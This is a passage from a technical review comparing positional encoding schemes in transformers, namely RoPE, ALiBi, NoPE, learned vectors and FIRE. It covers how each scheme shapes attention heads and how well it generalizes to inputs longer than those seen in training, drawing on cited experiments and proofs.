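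A RoPE model of protein sequences provides a counterexample. Proteins usually begin with the amino acid methionine, so the model has to recognise the first position. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) gave heads at later positions the rotations they would have had at the first. The more heads it changed, the more strongly the model predicted methionine at those later positions. The heads that supplied the signal were in early and middle layers, and their contributions overlapped. Most responded to position through RoPE alone, although in one head rotation explained only 10 percent of the preference for the start marker.

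Several heads detected position, and a single later head, L6H8, then read their combined signal. The prediction depended critically on what L6H8 copied. RoPE evidently doesn't force a trained model to detect position in a single head.

### Matched language models

No study appears to have trained matched language models under all the main schemes and then compared their previous-token and induction heads. The closest comparison concerns attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* replaced RoPE in a language model with other encodings and measured the percentage of heads that gave the first token more than a set share of attention.

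| Encoding | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 20.35% | 3.81 |
| Fixed absolute vectors | 32.73% | 3.74 |
| Learned absolute vectors | 33.13% | 3.79 |
| ALiBi | 20.78% | 3.71 |
| RoPE | 18.18% | 3.73 |

All five models have sinks, which supports the paper's conclusion that the encoding doesn't affect whether sinks emerge. But sinks were over 50 percent more common with absolute vectors than with the other schemes. A likely reason is that an absolute vector marks the first position directly, and heads can learn to detect that mark, as they do in GPT-2. The table has only one result for each encoding, so it doesn't show how much the percentages would vary between training runs.

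When only the encoding changed, ALiBi produced almost the same share of sink heads as no positional encoding. This result bears on Schallon's claim that steep distance penalties cause heads in BLOOM to collapse onto the first token. The penalties may influence which heads become sinks, but they don't seem to create many extra ones.

The best controlled evidence on induction comes from varying the strength of a single scheme. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small five times on Wikipedia text, each time multiplying the learned position vectors by a different factor before adding them to the token embeddings. A factor of 0 gives a NoPE model.

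They then calculated how much of a head's attention falls on the token after an earlier copy of the current token, which is where an induction head should attend. The table shows the average over the heads they identified as induction heads.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction score | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 0.0024 | 0.0038 | 0.0055 |
| Perplexity | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 19.8 |

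Doubling the usual strength of the vectors more than doubled the score, while the number of induction heads fell. Perplexity hardly changed, so models with different heads can predict text about equally well. Mistry and colleagues suggest that stronger vectors make neighbouring positions more similar, which helps the model link each token with the next.

But all these scores are very low. On a sequence of 500 different tokens repeated once, a perfect induction head would score about 0.5, while perfectly even attention would score 0.0007, the same as the model before training. When Mistry and colleagues trained the model on a much larger dataset at the normal strength, the score reached 0.05, about nine times the highest value in the table. The five models therefore had only the beginnings of induction heads, and the differences between them might shrink or change with more training.

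The vectors were also trainable, so a model with a small factor could compensate by learning longer vectors. The experiment may show that stronger vectors help induction heads develop sooner, without showing that they are necessary for strong induction heads.

### Why some heads are easier to learn

Wang and Sato (2024), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, explain how an encoding could affect the speed of learning. They study a two-layer transformer whose first layer has to find the previous token and whose second layer performs induction. They train each of three matrices with one gradient step. The text contains trigger words, each always followed by the same word within a sequence.

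With absolute vectors, the model has to learn separately that position 10 should attend to position 9, position 11 to position 10, and so on. Leaving out small terms and constants, the strength of the learned link at position $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{t}\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{t}\Bigr)P_{t-1},$$

where $P_{t-1}$ is the probability that the first trigger word appears at position $t-1$. Even if that probability were the same everywhere, the link at position 100 would be about nine times weaker than at position 10.

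With a relative encoding, the model needs only one link, for offset 1. Examples from anywhere in the text strengthen it, and it works equally well at every position. Wang and Sato prove their theorem for a simplified scheme that adds a vector for each offset to the keys, so it doesn't cover RoPE.

Their relative scheme has its own drawback. The first layer learns to connect each query word with the vector for offset 1, so the connection is missing for words that never occurred in training. With absolute vectors, the head matches one position with another, so it can find the previous token whatever the words are.

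The theory probably exaggerates the weakness of absolute position vectors. It assumes the vectors for different positions are almost perpendicular, so learning about one position doesn't help with the next. But GPT-2's learned vectors form a helix, which means a single rotation can work for nearly every position.

Wang and Sato also prove that a three-layer transformer can perform induction without any positional encoding. This is consistent with the earlier argument that two layers are too few without an encoding, but the proof doesn't show how easily training would find suitable weights.

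Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, measured this difficulty at the very start of training. They define a score for how closely a head follows a chosen attention pattern:

$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j\le i} c_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j\le i}c_{ij}=0.$$

$T$ is the length of the text, and the weights $c_{ij}$ describe the pattern. For a previous-token head attending from "again" in "Dog bites man again", $c$ is 1 for "man" and −1/3 for each of the other three tokens. A head that gives "man" 70 percent of its attention and the others 10 percent each scores 0.6 at that token, and a head that attends evenly to all four tokens scores 0.

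The gradient of $A$ measures how quickly a small change in the head's weights can move the head towards the pattern. Gelberg and colleagues compared this gradient in RoPE and NoPE transformers with random initial weights, using one pattern for attention to the previous token and another for attention to the current token. The gradients were much larger with RoPE for both patterns, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

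Gelberg and colleagues start their explanation with the token embeddings, which are all close to zero at first and therefore close to each other. In a NoPE model, similar token vectors lead to nearly even attention, which keeps the vectors similar when they reach the next layer. They prove that if the embeddings differ by at most a small $\varepsilon$, then the score and its gradients stay below a constant times $\varepsilon$ in every layer, with high probability. RoPE avoids this problem because its rotations distinguish positions even when all the words are the same.

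The theorem concerns only the start of training, but the RoPE model had a lower loss than the NoPE model throughout training on 16 billion tokens of web text.

In a blogger's small demonstration, *Transformer Positional Encodings* (2025), models with one layer and one head had to output the letter that appeared four places earlier in a random sequence of 32. Models using sinusoidal vectors, learned vectors or RoPE made no mistakes, and their heads attended mainly to the position four places back. The heads differed in how sharply they focused on that position, with learned vectors producing the sharpest focus.

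On alternating sequences such as "ABABAB", the same three encodings again gave perfect accuracy, but their attention maps differed. The RoPE head spread its attention evenly over all earlier copies of a letter, while the sinusoidal head focused on the first or second letter of the sequence. Both heads work because every copy of the letter contains the same information.

Without an encoding, the model was right only 17 percent of the time on the random letters. Blind guessing would be right 4 percent of the time, but always choosing the most frequent letter so far would match the model's score of about 17 percent without any knowledge of order. With eight layers, the model's accuracy rose to 81 percent and attention in the later layers became much sharper.

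In *Contextual Counting* (2024), a study of small transformers on a counting task, the best RoPE and NoPE models learned identical circuits, with the same attention heads. RoPE models were much more likely to reach that solution, and NoPE models often failed to find a good one.

Gelberg and colleagues found something similar in language models by removing the encoding partway through training. They trained a model with RoPE for 14,000 steps, then without it for another 2,000. At the original text length, its loss matched that of a model trained with RoPE for all 16,000 steps, and its perplexity was lower than that of a model trained without an encoding from the start. This shows that a NoPE network can use weights that it would have learned slowly without RoPE. It doesn't prove that the same heads survived, since the GPT-2 experiments with different vector strengths show that equal loss doesn't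 guarantee the same heads.

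## Which schemes work beyond the training length?

At the training length, RoPE and NoPE models can reach nearly the same loss. On longer inputs, the schemes differ much more, and their ranking depends on what the experimenter measures.

Many studies measure perplexity on text longer than the training length. A model can keep perplexity steady by attending only to nearby tokens, because these often suffice to predict the next word. For example, if every head attends only to the last 200 tokens, each prediction uses about as much text in a 5,000-token article as in a 500-token one, so perplexity hardly changes.

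Other studies check whether the model still solves longer problems correctly. If the same model has to repeat a list of 300 words, each word it needs is about 300 tokens back, where no head can attend to it. Perplexity can therefore stay steady in a model that fails completely on longer tasks.

### What changes in a longer input

Suppose a model trains on inputs of 512 tokens and then receives 5,000. The table shows what its heads meet for the first time.

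| Scheme | New beyond the training length |
|---|---|
| Learned absolute | Positions with no vector, or with a vector that training never changed |
| Sinusoidal | Position vectors that the formula supplies but training never used |
| RoPE | Angles that the slow pairs never reached |
| T5 bias | No new numbers, because all offsets beyond 128 share one |
| ALiBi | Larger penalties |
| NoPE | No position values, but more tokens to choose from |

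In a RoPE head with 64 pairs and the standard base, 33 pairs do not complete a turn within a training length of 512 tokens. Longer offsets rotate these pairs to angles that did not occur in training. The fast pairs have passed through every angle many times, though not in every combination with the slow ones.

T5's position biases are all trained only if the training inputs are longer than 128 tokens. With shorter inputs, the biases for the longest distances between tokens receive no training, so T5 is not fully protected when it runs on longer inputs.

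Inputs longer than the training length affect ALiBi's steep and gentle heads differently. A head with slope 1/2 subtracts 255 points from the attention score of a token 511 places back, so distant tokens already had effectively no weight during training. With slope 1/256, the largest penalty rises from 2 points on a 512-token input to almost 20 on a 5,000-token one. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) identifies these unfamiliar penalties as a possible cause of poor performance.

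Adding tokens dilutes attention even without a positional encoding. If one token's logit is 7 points above all the others, it receives 68 percent of the attention among 512 tokens but only 18 percent among 5,000. This dilution affects heads that match content under every scheme, although ALiBi's penalties exclude many of the distant tokens.

### ALiBi and steady perplexity

In 2021, Press and colleagues tested ALiBi mainly by measuring perplexity on text longer than the training blocks. They trained versions of a 247-million-parameter model that differed only in positional encoding, using 512-token blocks of Wikipedia articles.

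| Encoding | 512 tokens | 712 | 1,012 | 2,512 | 12,512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | 20.05 | 24.86 | 43.54 | 132.41 | 373.17 |
| RoPE | 20.07 | 19.79 | 21.37 | 31.58 | 69.70 |
| T5 bias | 19.65 | 19.10 | 18.79 | 20.41 | 64.94 |
| ALiBi | 19.73 | 19.14 | 18.73 | 18.41 | 18.31 |

The sinusoidal model began to fail after about 50 extra tokens. RoPE improved for the first 200 extra tokens and the T5 bias for the first 600, while ALiBi remained at its best level beyond 12,000. The T5 bias also halved the training speed in the ALiBi paper's implementation, which was a practical reason to look for a simpler scheme.

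The results were less one-sided for models with 1.3 billion parameters. At the training length of 512 tokens, ALiBi's perplexity was 9.79, slightly worse than the sinusoidal model's 9.71. At 1,024 tokens, ALiBi's perplexity fell to 9.30, while the sinusoidal model's rose to 37.05. At 2,048 tokens, ALiBi's rose to 9.54, still far below the sinusoidal model's 105.42.

Press and colleagues then examined whether ALiBi models use the additional text. Their main evaluation cut a long document into separate blocks, so the first predictions in each block had little context. A tenth of predictions have 100 tokens of context or fewer when blocks are 1,000 tokens long, compared with a twentieth when they are 2,000 tokens long. Longer blocks can therefore lower perplexity even if the model never uses tokens from further back than it did in training.

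To remove this effect, they moved a window through the text one token at a time, so every prediction had as much context as the window allowed. The next table shows perplexity for the models with a training length of 512 tokens.

| Encoding | Window of 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | 18.35 | 204.42 | 306.19 | 360.12 |
| T5 bias | 17.92 | 18.51 | 22.62 | 30.77 |
| ALiBi | 17.98 | 17.92 | 18.28 | 18.30 |

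Almost all of ALiBi's improvement disappeared. More context is useful, as shown by an ALiBi model trained on 3,072 tokens, which reached a perplexity of 16.96 with a window of that size. The model trained on 512 tokens evidently could not use the extra context. Press and colleagues acknowledge that ALiBi may not use contexts longer than those in training. The T5 bias's perplexity rose substantially in this test, from 17.92 to 30.77, although they describe it, like ALiBi's, as relatively flat.

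Changing the evaluation method reverses one of the ALiBi paper's best-known comparisons. On separate blocks of 3,072 tokens, the ALiBi model with the short training length had a lower perplexity (18.40) than a sinusoidal model trained at that length (18.67). With the moving window, the sinusoidal model had the lower perplexity, 18.03 to 18.30.

According to Kazemnejad and colleagues, Chi and colleagues (2023) reproduced ALiBi's stability with a mask that hides every token outside a fixed window. This comes close to showing directly that perplexity can stay steady without long-range attention. ALiBi's stability is still valuable, since a model that ignores distant text is much more useful than one that breaks down. But it is little evidence of whether the model can find a fact 5,000 tokens back.

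### Correct answers on longer problems

In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues directly tested how well five encodings work beyond the training length. They trained decoders with about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten synthetic tasks, using three random seeds for each combination of task and encoding. For the absolute encoding, they used sinusoidal vectors because a learned table has no rows for positions beyond the training length.

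The simplest tasks were copying and reversing a list of words. The mathematical tasks included addition, sorting, evaluating a polynomial, summing digits modulo 10, and parity (deciding whether a list contains an even number of 1s). In LEGO, the model followed a chain of variable assignments. The last two tasks came from existing datasets. In SCAN, the model turned commands such as "jump twice" into a list of actions, and in PCFG, it applied a series of editing operations to a string.

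The tasks generated for the study had training examples of length up to 20 and test examples of length up to 40. Length was, for example, the number of words in a list or digits in a number. An output counted as correct only if it matched the right answer exactly.

Most models were perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths. On longer problems, NoPE matched or beat the T5 bias, which was the best explicit encoding. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and RoPE and sinusoidal vectors did poorly, with RoPE slightly better. ALiBi's clear lead in perplexity therefore did not carry over to these tasks.

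The paper summarises its results as average ranks, so a scheme can rank first and still score poorly. On addition, for example, the study succeeded only up to 1.125 times the training length, according to Zhou and colleagues. NoPE ranked first overall by failing less than the other schemes, which does not mean it solved length generalization.

Writing out intermediate steps did not remove the need for a good encoding. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested several formats for these steps on the mathematical tasks, and they helped only with addition. In the addition models, NoPE and T5 heads attended to both nearby and distant tokens, ALiBi heads favoured nearby tokens, and RoPE and sinusoidal heads spread their attention more evenly over distances. NoPE and T5 also performed best, which suggests that addition requires attention to both nearby and distant tokens. But the comparison averaged attention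 over all heads and layers, so it does not show which heads mattered.

They also trained three larger models, with about a billion parameters each, on computer code in blocks of 1,024 tokens, and measured perplexity on longer inputs. RoPE's perplexity rose sharply, while NoPE and ALiBi performed similarly up to almost twice the training length. Beyond that, ALiBi was more stable than NoPE, although NoPE had done better than ALiBi when the same group scored answers instead of perplexity.

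### When absolute vectors beat NoPE

A position vector that was never used in training is unlikely to work. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, avoided this problem by starting each training example at a random position in the table of learned position vectors. The tables had at least 150 vectors, and the training inputs had length 50 or less. "Dog bites man again" could occupy positions 1 to 4 in one example and 97 to 100 in another. Every vector was therefore trained, although no input was longer than 50.

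One task was to copy a string in which no token occurs twice, which an induction head can do. The models with absolute position vectors still succeeded at lengths of 101 to 150, but the NoPE models did not.

Lack of capacity probably does not explain NoPE's failure. For this task, the NoPE network had four layers with four heads each, while the network with absolute vectors had two layers with one head each.

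This result is consistent with the earlier ranking. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared NoPE with sinusoidal vectors for positions outside the training range, whereas Huang and colleagues compared it with learned vectors that had all been trained. Together, the studies show that position vectors can help when the model has seen them in training and do harm when it hasn't.

The tests also differ in scope and length. Kazemnejad and colleagues averaged over ten tasks and tested up to twice the training length, while Huang and colleagues looked at each task separately and tested up to three times. A NoPE model that represents position only approximately may succeed on a list of 40 words and fail on one of 150.

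### Which tasks should generalize?

Huang and colleagues ran these experiments to test a theory. It starts from an idealised transformer that uses the same weights at every input length, with all weights stored to a fixed precision. Such a model can use position in only two ways. Its token vectors may contain a repeating signal, such as whether a position is odd or even, and its heads may add a term for nearby offsets:

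$$a_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j + \phi(i-j), \qquad \phi(r)=0 \ \text{ for all } r>\tau.$$

The function $\phi$ can take any value at offsets up to some limit $\tau$, which must not grow with input length. The simplest case is a previous-token head, where $\phi(1)=1$ and $\phi$ is zero at every other offset. The version for NoPE has neither the repeating signal nor $\phi$.

The main theorem concerns an idealised form of training. For each length $n$, the procedure considers all transformers that are correct on every input up to length $n/2$, and chooses one that is nearly as simple as possible. The measure of simplicity adds up the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights and the term

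$$\sum_{j}\bigl|p_1^\top M p_j\bigr|^2 ,$$

taken over all heads, where $M$ is the head's query-key matrix as before.

This last term is important because offsets above $n/2$ never occur in training, so the data cannot prevent a head from attending strongly at those offsets by accident. The penalty keeps such attention at zero unless the task needs it. Ordinary training has no such penalty, but Huang and colleagues argue that random initial position vectors in many dimensions have nearly the same effect, because their dot products start out close to zero.

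The theorem states that the idealised transformer can perform the task at every length if and only if, once $n$ is large enough, the procedure always chooses a model that is correct up to length $n$ and the model's complexity does not grow without limit as $n$ increases. The theorem does not estimate how large $n$ has to be.

The theory predicts the following results for some familiar tasks.

| Task | Absolute vectors | NoPE |
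|---|---|---|
| Deciding which of two symbols is more frequent | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting | Yes | Yes |
| Copying without repeated tokens | Yes | No |
| Recognising an even number of identical tokens | Yes | No |
| Copying with repeated tokens | No | No |
| Adding long numbers | No | No |
| Parity | No | No |

Counting and sorting depend on which tokens are present, not where they are, so NoPE is enough. Copying without repeats requires a previous-token head, which the term $\phi$ supplies. Recognising whether the number of identical tokens is even requires the repeating odd-even signal.

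Repeats make copying much harder. In "Dog bites man. Dog sees cat", the token after "Dog" could be "bites" or "sees", so the model also has to compare the surrounding words. Repeated passages can be any length, so the model may need to compare any number of tokens, but $\phi$ reaches back only $\tau$ tokens.

Huang and colleagues prove the limit by cutting an input of $2N$ tokens in half. Because the precision is fixed and $\phi$ is local, a head can sort the keys in the first half into only a limited number of groups, which does not grow with $N$. Computation in the second half depends on the first only through the size of each group and the sum of its values, which take a number of bits proportional to $\log N$. Copying an arbitrary string of $N$ symbols takes a number of bits proportional to $N$. For a million binary symbols, $\log_2 N$ is about 20, while the string contains a million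 bits. The same argument rules out addition, because adding zero to a number means copying it, but parity needs a separate proof.

Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a NoPE model can recover every position, but their method needs more precision as the text gets longer. A NoPE model can therefore copy strings up to a given length. This does not contradict the NoPE predictions, because Huang and colleagues require a fixed precision to suffice at every length.

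The experiments covered eight algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules. The theory correctly predicted that models with absolute vectors would succeed on 13 of the languages and fail on the other four. Its predictions for the algorithmic tasks were also correct for both encodings.

The agreement is impressive, but the experimental setup favored generalization. Huang and colleagues chose each network's size by its accuracy at lengths of 51 to 100, beyond the training length. For most tasks, they also averaged only over runs that were perfect at the training lengths. The results show that training can find a solution that generalizes on these tasks, but not how often an ordinary training run finds one.

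The theory covers only learned absolute vectors and NoPE. Its local term $\phi$ resembles what RoPE and the T5 bias provide, but Huang and colleagues leave extending the theory to those schemes for later work.

### Randomised positions

Random starting positions help absolute vectors but not relative schemes. Shifting all four tokens of "Dog bites man again" by 96 places leaves every offset unchanged, so the largest offset for a RoPE head is still 3.

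Ruoss and colleagues (2023) proposed a stronger change, which Zhou and colleagues describe and use. During training, their method draws position numbers at random from a range larger than any test input and assigns them in increasing order. The four tokens might receive positions 8, 31, 32 and 77. This trains the heads on long offsets and large position numbers even though the text is short.

The method causes a problem for heads that count tokens. In this example, the previous token is 23, 1 or 45 positions away, depending on which token is attending. A RoPE head that turns its query back by exactly one step would usually miss the previous token. The head has to learn to attend to the nearest earlier position instead.

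*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling* extends the idea by drawing positions that need not be whole numbers. Sinusoidal vectors and RoPE gained most from the method, which is consistent with the account that longer inputs otherwise produce unfamiliar vectors or angles in these schemes. ALiBi improved on every task, but by less, and it still did worse than NoPE on reversal, addition, SCAN and one version of copying.

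### A hard window for copying

Hard-ALiBi (Jelassi et al., 2024) replaces ALiBi's gradual penalty with a cut-off. Some heads attend only to the last $m$ tokens, with no penalty inside that window. Others have no positional bias and can attend to the whole input.

Two short windows are enough to find the previous token. Suppose one head has a window of one token and another a window of two, and both use the same value matrix and give equal logits to the tokens they can see. At "man" in "Dog bites man again", the first head outputs $v_{\text{man}}$ and the second outputs the average of $v_{\text{bites}}$ and $v_{\text{man}}$. The layer's output matrix can then combine them:

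$$2\cdot\frac{v_{\text{bites}}+v_{\text{man}}}{2} - v_{\text{man}} = v_{\text{bites}} .$$

This works at any position and for repeated words, and it works the same way however long the text is. Hard-ALiBi supplies both parts of induction, because in the next layer a head without a bias can use the result to find a match at any distance. Every ordinary ALiBi head penalises distant matches.

Huang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that transformers can copy strings longer than those in training if the strings avoid repeated sequences of tokens. Their theory predicts the same limit for transformers with absolute vectors.

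### Addition and the luck of the seed

Addition shows how much the format of a problem matters. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits. They wrote the digits in reverse order, so the model could carry as people do on paper, and marked each column with a letter.

Their best encoding was FIRE, a relative scheme that adds a trained bias to each logit:

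$$b(i,j) = f\!\left(\frac{\psi(i-j)}{\psi(\max\{L,i\})}\right), \qquad \psi(x)=\log(cx+1).$$

Here $f$ is a small neural network, and $c$ and $L$ are trained numbers. The fraction compares the offset with the position of the reading token, so it stays between 0 and 1 for inputs of any length, and $f$ never receives a value outside the range it trained on. However, the bias for a given offset is no longer the same at every position. For example, with $c=1$ and positions above $L$, the fraction for the previous token falls from 0.15 at position 100 to 0.10 at position 1,000.

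With randomised positions, the best of ten FIRE models added 100-digit numbers, 2.5 times the training length, with more than 98 percent accuracy. The best models with RoPE, NoPE and KerpleLog (a relative of ALiBi with a trained logarithmic penalty) visibly lost accuracy beyond 60 digits. This result conflicts with the study by Kazemnejad and colleagues, which ranked NoPE first but did not include FIRE.

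The effects of the other ingredients depended on the encoding. Randomised positions helped FIRE substantially but harmed KerpleLog. Inserting extra tokens at random between the digits helped RoPE and KerpleLog a little but clearly harmed NoPE and FIRE.

Without the column letters, none of the four encodings generalized. In a smaller experiment, models trained on ten digits often used digits next to the correct ones when adding eleven-digit numbers. With the letters, the model does not have to count positions. The failure without them fits the prediction by Huang and colleagues that plain addition will not generalize, although their theory does not cover FIRE.

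Success also depended heavily on chance. Zhou and colleagues trained ten FIRE models on the same data in the same order and varied only the random initial weights. All ten had almost no training error and were perfect on numbers of up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. Changing the order of the training data also had a large effect, although a few sets of initial weights did well with any order.

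FIRE can therefore reach 98 percent, but a typical run does not. The variation between runs also weakens confidence in earlier rankings. Kazemnejad and colleagues used three seeds for each combination, and with differences this large, two similar encodings could easily end up in the wrong order. Their main finding, that NoPE and T5 outperform RoPE and sinusoidal vectors, is more reliable because it held across many tasks.

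### The ranking since 2025

No scheme now performs best on every kind of longer input. ALiBi still has the strongest record of keeping perplexity steady without further training. On synthetic tasks, the ranking depends on the task, and NoPE, which ranked first in 2023, no longer does so in general. Developers of large language models have mostly settled on RoPE and extend its range with additional training.

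RoPE has an advantage over NoPE when a model can learn about length from a related task. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) studies models trained on long examples of an auxiliary task but only short examples of the main one. The ability to handle long inputs transferred less well to the main task when the researchers removed RoPE from the same architecture. They suggest that this may help explain RoPE's success in practice, since real training data mix many tasks of different lengths. The result is also consistent with NoPE's earlier lead in the experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues, who trained each model on a single task.

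*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) compares RoPE with learned absolute vectors on a purely positional task, in which a model with one layer and one head must return the token a fixed number of places before the end of a random sequence. As the title indicates, the paper favours RoPE. The same rotation selects the required offset wherever the sequence ends, whereas with learned vectors a longer sequence ends at a position that never occurred in training. Random starting positions could remove that obstacle, so the result doesn't contradict the experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which absolute vectors succeeded.

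Absolute positions can also work very well on longer inputs if they are counted from the right. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) tested logic problems in which the part to solve first is always at the far right. An encoding that numbers tokens from the right gave this part the same position vectors at every length, and reached 99.9 percent accuracy when the researchers extended the problems to length 20. ALiBi came second with 96 percent, but the researchers chose it for their system because, with numbering from the right, the model must recompute every position whenever it adds a token.

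For large models, comparisons now focus on how well a scheme adapts to longer inputs, rather than how well it handles them without preparation. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that ALiBi extends from about 1,000 training tokens to more than 8,000 without further training. Such claims need care, because the moving-window results from Press and colleagues show that stable perplexity over 8,000 tokens does not mean the model uses all of them.

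The same survey reports that RoPE generalizes better than ALiBi once developers rescale its positions and train the model a little more. Schröder and colleagues describe RoPE as the default encoding in 2026 and give its better results in later comparisons with ALiBi as one explanation. RoPE was near the bottom of the 2023 ranking and has since become the standard choice, although it still doesn't extrapolate well without rescaling and extra training. After that training, the longer inputs are no longer entirely new to the model.

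## Which heads fail first on longer inputs?

In the most direct experiment on this question, positional heads failed before semantic heads on inputs longer than those in training. One might expect the opposite, because semantic heads rely mainly on the slow pairs of a RoPE model, and only these pairs reach unfamiliar angles on longer inputs.

### Counting steps and matching letters

The experiment uses the two puzzles from a 2026 study in which Urrutia and colleagues trained a separate 12-layer RoPE model on each. Every input has 16 tokens followed by a question token, and the model must make one to four hops to reach the answer.

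In the counting puzzle, each number gives the distance back to the next stop. In "p q r 3 1 2", the model starts at the final 2, goes back two places to the 3, then back three places to the answer, p. In the letter puzzle, each token is a pair of characters, and its second letter leads to the earlier pair that begins with that letter. In "a4 b7 ca hb ec", the model goes from "ec" to "ca" and then to the answer, "a4".

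The counting model moves the answer towards the end of the input, one hop at a time. In the example, a positional head copies p from three places back into the vector for the 3. In a later layer, another positional head copies that p from two places back into the vector for the final 2, at the end of the input. These heads copy only letters, so one that attends to the 3 before p arrives copies nothing. Semantic heads in the remaining layers pass the answer on unchanged. The letter model needs only semantic heads, both to match letters and to pass on the result.

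The heads also form at different times. In the counting model, positional heads appear one after another, and the model learns one-hop puzzles first, then two-, three- and four-hop puzzles. The semantic heads that pass on the answer are ready early. The letter model learns all four kinds of puzzle at nearly the same time, because the last semantic head to form is in the final layer and every answer depends on it.

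The two models use different frequencies. In the counting model, the average frequency, weighted by use, was between 0.87 and 1 radian per token in the first four layers and about 0.005 in the last seven. In the letter model, it was below 0.006 in ten of the twelve layers.

To test longer inputs, Urrutia and colleagues added tokens before the part that contains the answer. The steps needed to reach the answer stayed the same, and the model could ignore the added tokens. On the letter puzzle, accuracy stayed above 90 percent up to 850 tokens, 53 times the original length of 16. The counting model barely generalized to longer inputs. Since the answer was never further away than in training, this experiment shows how easily distant tokens distract a head, but it doesn't show whether a head can find a distant answer.

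### The gap between the best logit and its rival

Urrutia and colleagues explain the difference with the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. They built one idealised head for each puzzle, with a single rotating pair and with queries and keys of length 1. For inputs of length $n$, they prove that the gaps are at most

$$\Delta_{\text{count}} \le \min\left\{1-\cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{letter}} \le 1-\cos(\omega-n\theta).$$

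The counting head works like the previous-token construction, with identical keys and a query turned back by the required number of steps. Its first limit, $1-\cos\theta$, comes from the token next to the target. The second comes from false peaks. If the circle is divided into $n$ equal arcs, two of the $n+1$ angles $0, \theta, 2\theta, \ldots, n\theta$ must share an arc, so some number of steps turns the pair back to within $2\pi/n$ of its starting angle. A token that many steps from the target has almost the same logit. The argument assumes that this token lies inside the input, which is safe when the counts are small and the input is long.

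The letter head places the eight letters around a circle, 45 degrees apart ($\omega = 2\pi/8$). Rotation gradually turns a distant wrong letter towards the angle of the right one.

The table uses the frequencies from Urrutia and colleagues' plot, 0.8 for counting and 0.0027 for letters. The "factor" columns show how much the head would have to multiply its logits by to give the target nine times as much attention as the token with the next-highest attention, if the logit gap between them were as large as the bound allows.

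| Input length | Counting gap, at most | Factor | Letter gap, at most | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.068 | 32 | 0.261 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 1,100 | 0.130 | 17 |

At the training length, the letter head's limit is about four times the counting head's. At length 100, it is 66 times as large.

These bounds predict the right order but get the lengths wrong. At 0.0027 radians per token, the letter bound reaches zero at length 291, where a wrong letter is indistinguishable from the right one, but the trained model was still above 90 percent accurate at length 850. That frequency is the lowest of the twelve layer averages, so any other layer's average would put the zero at a shorter length. The trained heads evidently do better than the one-pair construction, probably because they combine several pairs. The slowest of their 64 pairs turns at 0.00012 radians per token and would move the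 zero to a length of about 6,800.

The counting model could also have combined pairs to suppress its false peaks, but training did little to encourage this. A pair at 0.866 radians per token, the average in three of its early layers, returns to 99.98 percent of its peak 29 tokens beyond the target, and no training input was long enough to have a token at that distance. Previous-token heads in large models learn from much longer texts, so their false peaks may be less harmful than this experiment suggests.

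### The same puzzles in large models

Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-hop versions of both puzzles to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. They turned reasoning off, so the models had to answer at once. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| List length | GPT 5.4: counting, letters | GPT 5.5: counting, letters | Sonnet 3.7: counting, letters |
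|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87, 98 | 56, 95 | 34, 89 |
| 32 | 45, 99 | 23, 96 | 15, 88 |
| 100 | 8, 85 | 7, 66 | 6, 86 |
| 300 | 6, 40 | 4, 50 | 5, 80 |

Counting failed much sooner in all three models. But this result can't confirm a RoPE mechanism, because the study gives no evidence that any of them uses RoPE, and a model that cannot count to 60 in a single step would fail under any encoding. The counts also seem to grow with the list, since the count in one prompt example goes back to the first symbol, whereas in the small models the answer stayed close.

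These inputs were also not longer than those in training. The longest list here had 300 symbols, and *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) includes GPT 5.5 among the models with a context window of a million tokens.

The choice of models also favoured letter matching. To qualify, a model had to score at least 85 percent on the letter puzzle at length 16, but there was no minimum score for counting. The letter requirement excluded GPT 4.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Models also had to answer with a single token, which excluded Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Both companies have since released newer models.

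### Slow rotation only delays the failure of semantic heads

Letter matching kept working on longer inputs than counting did. But Barbero and colleagues prove that if a head's only pair of dimensions rotates, the head cannot reliably attend to a chosen token wherever it appears in a long enough text.

The proof uses the fact that a rotating pair eventually comes arbitrarily close to any angle. Suppose the target has the highest logit and that logit is positive. One swap can move the target to a distance where its logit is negative. If it is still the highest, a second swap can move another token to a distance where that token's logit is positive. The target then no longer has the highest logit, so it receives at most half the attention. If the highest logit was already negative, one swap is enough. The theorem guarantees that some arrangement of the tokens makes the head fail, but it doesn't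 guarantee that ordinary texts do.

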